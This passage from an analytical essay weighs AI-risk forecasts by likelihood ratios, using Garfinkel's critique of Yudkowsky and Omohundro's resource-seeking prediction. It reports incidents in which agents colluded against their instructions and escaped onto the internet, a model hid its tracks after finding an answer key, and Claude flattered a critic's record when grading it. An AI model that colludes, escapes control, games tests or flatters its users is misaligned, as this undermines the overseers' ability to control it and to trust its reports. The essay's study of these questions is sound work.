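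Garfinkel himself considered three more examples disputable. One was about the small team with a few insights. The other two concerned Yudkowsky's confidence in his arguments, such as those that led him to put the chance of disaster at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought these arguments had large gaps at the time. He added that Yudkowsky did not seem to have taken this mixed record into account.

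Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had used the ones that first came to mind. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, a commenter asked why he hadn't chosen them fairly. Garfinkel defended his selection on the grounds that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. That is a fair reason to publish the failures, but selected failures don't show how accurate Yudkowsky's predictions were overall, and neither do selected successes.

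The failures can still be informative if careful people rarely make errors of that kind. Garfinkel argued that few twenty-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years working to prevent it. He also thought this error closely resembled Yudkowsky's current prediction about AI.

One critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky disowns, on his website, anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Another commenter replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. That is true, but a forecaster who has learned from a miss is less likely to repeat it. The critic also found a later passage in which Yudkowsky mentions his 1999 dates and suggests he has since learned to give probability distributions. Garfinkel had been looking for a more specific account of what the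 nanotechnology error taught Yudkowsky about forecasting disaster from AI.

### The case that alignment has gone well

Optimists have claimed success too. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that, by several measures, models had become more aligned as they became more capable. He also saw no "very significant scheming or collusion", so developers could use some models to monitor others. He called this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far.

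Barak published this in March, a few months before the Hugging Face attack, in which many agents worked together against their instructions. He gave no probability that collusion would stay rare. Suppose someone with his outlook would have given large-scale collusion a 10% chance by the end of the summer, and a pessimist would have given it 30%. The attack would then favour the pessimist by 3 to 1. Barak himself might have given more than 10%, because he had warned that the absence of scheming needed continued tracking and that alignment wasn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

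His claim about the trend could also still be true despite the attack. The average model can become better behaved while the worst incident of the year becomes more serious, because companies run more agents and each agent can do more. Since optimists can point to the average and pessimists to the worst case, both sides should choose which measure to use before they see the results.

Pessimists who assign a high probability to one outcome must also assign a low probability to its opposite. Alexander expects a superintelligent AI to avoid giving people any warning of what it will do. Someone who applied that idea to the models of early 2026 could explain their good behaviour as concealment. But if the theory implied a 90% chance of good behaviour, it implied at most a 10% chance of an obvious break-in, so such a break-in counts against it. Alexander avoids this problem by applying the idea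 only to future systems.

The same arithmetic applies to how little harm the attack did. Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for finding this reassuring, and compared his reaction to dismissing a cancer diagnosis because the first symptom is a mild cough. Suppose 90% of dangers that become severe start mildly, compared with 99% of those that never become severe. A mild start would then support Cowen's reading, but only by 1.1 to 1.

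### Omohundro's prediction, worked through

Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that capable goal-seeking systems would tend to acquire resources and resist interference unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. Whatever a system's goal is, more computers and money will usually help to achieve it, and a system that people have switched off can't achieve anything. He thought this applied even to a chess-playing robot.

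The prediction needs to be compared with rival views, and Alexander describes two suitable ones without naming them. One, which could be called the *imitation view*, is that language models have no goals and only continue text plausibly, so a model told to play a nice assistant will be nice. The other, which could be called the *habit view*, is that models repeat whatever their training rewarded, whether or not it is useful. Alexander's example is a version of ChatGPT that silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5% of unrelated conversations.

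For the AI agents of 2026, the three views imply different things:

- If Omohundro is right, agents should take access they weren't given, and work around people who might stop them, on many kinds of task.
- If the imitation view is right, agents should stay in the role they were given, although that role could be a hacker's.
- If the habit view is right, agents should break rules where training rewarded it, such as on tests with a score, and behave normally elsewhere.

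"Resist interference" can be read broadly, so that an agent resists if it evades restrictions or tampers with monitoring, or narrowly, so that it resists only if it tries to stop people from switching it off. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that "rogue" treats software as a person. "Resist" has the same drawback, so both readings here refer only to what the agent does.

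The table gives a range for the probability, under each view, of at least one well-documented case by the end of 2026. The ranges are guesses, and the ratios run from the least to the most favourable combination for Omohundro.

| Type of resistance and setting | Omohundro | Habit view | Imitation view | Ratio against habit | Ratio against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, in a hacking test | 80–95% | 60–90% | 10–40% | 0.9–1.6 | 2–9.5 |
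| Broad, in ordinary work | 60–90% | 20–50% | 5–20% | 1.2–4.5 | 3–18 |
| Narrow, in a hacking test | 50–80% | 10–40% | 5–30% | 1.3–8 | 1.7–16 |
| Narrow, in ordinary work | 40–80% | 5–20% | 2–10% | 2–16 | 4–40 |

The Hugging Face attack belongs in the first row. The agents were taking a test that called for hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to allow it. A listener who began with even odds between Omohundro and the imitation view should now give Omohundro a probability between 67% and 90%. If the alternative is the habit view, the probability stays between 47% and 61%. The attack is substantial evidence against the view that language models would merely play nice characters, but it provides little evidence about whether models have a general tendency to resist control.

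The fourth row would be a much better test, but Alexander's July article still left open whether the model would have resisted being turned off. If careful checks found no such resistance in ordinary work, that would favour the habit view over Omohundro's by a factor of between 1.3 and 4.8. Omohundro's defenders could reply that he allowed for designers counteracting the tendency, and that safety training had done so. That may be true, but they would need to say in advance how much training would be enough. Otherwise they could count any resistance as support for the theory and attribute any lack of it to training.

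Some of the evidence is just as hard to assign. Alexander describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came across an answer key. A tool for reading the model's internal state showed it working out how to cover its tracks, as Omohundro would expect. In another test, the same model broke out onto the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites, which is odd if it was trying to avoid interference.

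*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary review of the book of that name, reports that agents in the summer's incidents both acquired resources and sacrificed themselves for others. On Omohundro's argument, a system protects itself only because it needs to exist to reach its goal, so it might accept being stopped if others would reach the goal instead. This could explain the self-sacrifice, which otherwise looks like a miss for a theory that predicts self-protection. A judge who accepts this explanation should score the self-sacrifice as neutral, because self-protection would have counted as a hit.

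The table also requires only one case, which is easy to find when companies run huge numbers of agents. Omohundro predicted a tendency, so the share of agents that resist is better evidence than a single case. A judge also can't count the hundreds of agents in the attack as independent results, because they were taking the same test and communicating with one another.

### AI models as graders

Muehlhauser's exercise took far less work than recruiting a panel of volunteers, and other people can repeat it. But an AI model that grades old predictions has usually been trained on text written after the outcomes, including many arguments over who was right, so it can't easily estimate how surprising an event would have seemed in 2008.

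Telling a model to ignore later events may not help. In the comments on *Joshua Achiam public statement analysis*, a LessWrong post about an OpenAI researcher's views, someone tried a prompt for grading Yudkowsky's predictions that asked Claude to use its understanding of AI as of 29 March 2023. The commenter replaced Yudkowsky's name with that of Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that language models will lead to general AI. Claude rated Marcus's predictions "Mostly True", saying that many of his points still held in April 2024, more than a year after the prompt's date.

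The commenter concluded that "Claude likes saying nice things about people". The example is only one answer from an older model, but it shows why interpreting a model's grade requires knowing how often it gives the same grade to bad records. If a model grades 90% of good records and 75% of bad ones "mostly true", that grade is only 1.2 times as likely for a good record as for a bad one.

Muehlhauser used a less flattering prompt. He asked the model how accurate or prescient each document seemed and which of its claims were most clearly false or badly calibrated, then told it to look for mistakes in its findings. The wording could have biased the answers in either direction, since "prescient" encourages praise and the second question covers only faults. The choice of documents is a larger problem. All four came from the early AI safety community or its discussions, so it is unclear whether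 critics from that period would have received similar grades. The model also had a possible conflict of interest, since Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in the 2013 conversation.

A fairer exercise would give the model documents by worried and unworried authors from the same years. It would use the same prompt for every document, then repeat each assessment with the question worded in the opposite direction. The model should quote each prediction before judging it, so that human judges can check whether the author said it. If the grade changes with the wording, the judges should report both grades.

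### When the danger is real but the forecast is poor

Gwern defended Yudkowsky partly on the grounds that hardly anyone worried about AI when he began, whereas whole organisations now do. Garfinkel replied with an imaginary forecaster who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their estimates, but not to anywhere near 50%. This shift towards the forecaster's view would not have shown that the forecaster was well calibrated.

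No such war happened in the five years, so the outcome favours someone who had given it a 1% chance over the forecaster, who had given it 50%, by 0.99/0.50, or about 2 to 1. The forecaster was right that people should worry more about nuclear war, but still gave the worse forecast.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Garfinkel was undervaluing original ideas. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but argued that few people produce a coherent view of a new subject and that those who try will have mixed records. He would correct for the overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's view substantial weight. This is sensible for a researcher choosing which arguments to study, but a listener can accept someone's idea without accepting the probability they assign to it.

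Other decisions depend on the probability itself. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, gave the example of a donor choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention to prevent human extinction. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, preventing a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, pandemic work keeps more than half its value. Shah had the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Yudkowsky's considered estimate may have been nearer 95%, but even a 95% chance would cut the value of pandemic work by a factor of 20.

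The incidents of 2026 do little to settle which figure the donor should use. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and someone who puts it at 95% both already believed the danger was real, and both could easily have expected agents to escape from a test. If the first gave such an incident a 60% chance and the second gave it 90%, the incident favours the second by only 1.5 to 1.

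Alexander's open question could help distinguish between the two forecasters if each gave a probability for it. One version of the question is whether an AI company will report, by the end of 2027, that an agent doing ordinary work tried to prevent its own shutdown. If one forecaster said 70% and the other 10%, a yes would favour the first by 7 to 1 and a no would favour the second by 3 to 1.
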